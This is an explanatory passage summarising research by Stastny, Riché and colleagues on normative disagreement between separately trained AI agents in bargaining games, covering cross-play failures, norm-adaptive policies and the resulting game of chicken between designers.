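All these methods take the goal as given, but agents who know one another's costs can still disagree about which efficient outcome to aim for. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) study this problem for designers who train their agents separately and then deploy them to interact. They call it "normative disagreement" when the designers have trained their agents to maximize incompatible measures of welfare.

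Some claims about fairness are easy to reject. Suppose one equilibrium gives two agents payoffs of 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. The second agent prefers the latter, but its total is lower and its worse-off agent gets less, so no impartial measure of welfare would rank it higher. A measure is impartial if swapping the agents' payoffs doesn't change it. If the game is symmetric, a fair coin toss between the agents' favourite outcomes satisfies every impartial measure. The difficult cases are asymmetric games in which, for example, one outcome has the higher total and another is more equal.

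Stastny and colleagues compared two games that have one obvious cooperative outcome with two asymmetric bargaining games. They trained pairs of agents using two learning methods. In the first, each agent takes account of how its partner will learn. In the second, a version of tit-for-tat, an agent follows a policy that maximizes a given measure of welfare and punishes a partner that departs from it. They then tested each agent with a partner from a different pair.

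In the games with one obvious cooperative outcome, agents usually still cooperated with new partners. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse with a new partner that used the same measure of welfare, and much worse with one that used a different measure. A pair received full marks if it did as well as possible by any of the measures in the experiment, so the worse results were not due to scoring that favoured one measure.

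The agents failed in different ways in the two bargaining games. In one, two players get nothing unless they choose the same action, and each measure of welfare favours a different action. The tit-for-tat agents did not treat a mismatch as cheating, but they had no way to respond to it. In the other, agents move around a grid and collect coins. Their total payoff is highest if they always collect a shared coin together, but this benefits one agent more. An agent that also values equality expects the less fortunate one to take a coin of its own occasionally. When the less fortunate agent did so, its partner sometimes mistook this for defection and punished it.

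These experiments show that the problem can arise, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. The researchers chose the bargaining games to illustrate it, and they discarded some training runs, including those in which agents learned the more equal outcome despite being trained to maximize the total. The agents also had full knowledge of each other's rewards.

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can switch between standards. Their adaptive agent has a list of acceptable welfare measures and starts with one. If its partner seems to be following a different measure, the agent picks again at random from its list, and it punishes only behaviour it classifies as real defection. In the first bargaining game, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no measure in common. Making even one agent adaptive significantly improved cooperation in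 both games.

However, others can exploit an adaptive agent. If one agent accepts either measure and its partner accepts only equality, they will end up with equality. Take again the two plans that pay the agents either 5 and 2 or 3 each, with 1 each if they follow different plans. Each designer can make its agent flexible or have it insist on the plan it prefers. If two flexible agents settle on each plan half the time, the designers face this game:

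| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on 3 each |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is flexible** | 4, 2.5 | 3, 3 |
| **First agent insists on 5 and 2** | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of chicken. Each designer does better by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. If both insist, each agent gets a payoff of 1.

Better policies cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose both plans are equilibria, and the first agent follows its part of the unequal plan while the second follows its part of the equal one. The first agent can get at most 3, because otherwise it would have gained by leaving the equal plan. Likewise, the second agent can get at most 2. An agent that exceeds these limits against partners with other standards is not playing an equilibrium policy, so a partner can take advantage of it.

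Private information makes the disagreement harder to resolve. A designer that insists on equal shares may sincerely believe in equality, or may have noticed that equality gives its agent a payoff of 3 instead of 2, and its agent would behave the same way in either case.
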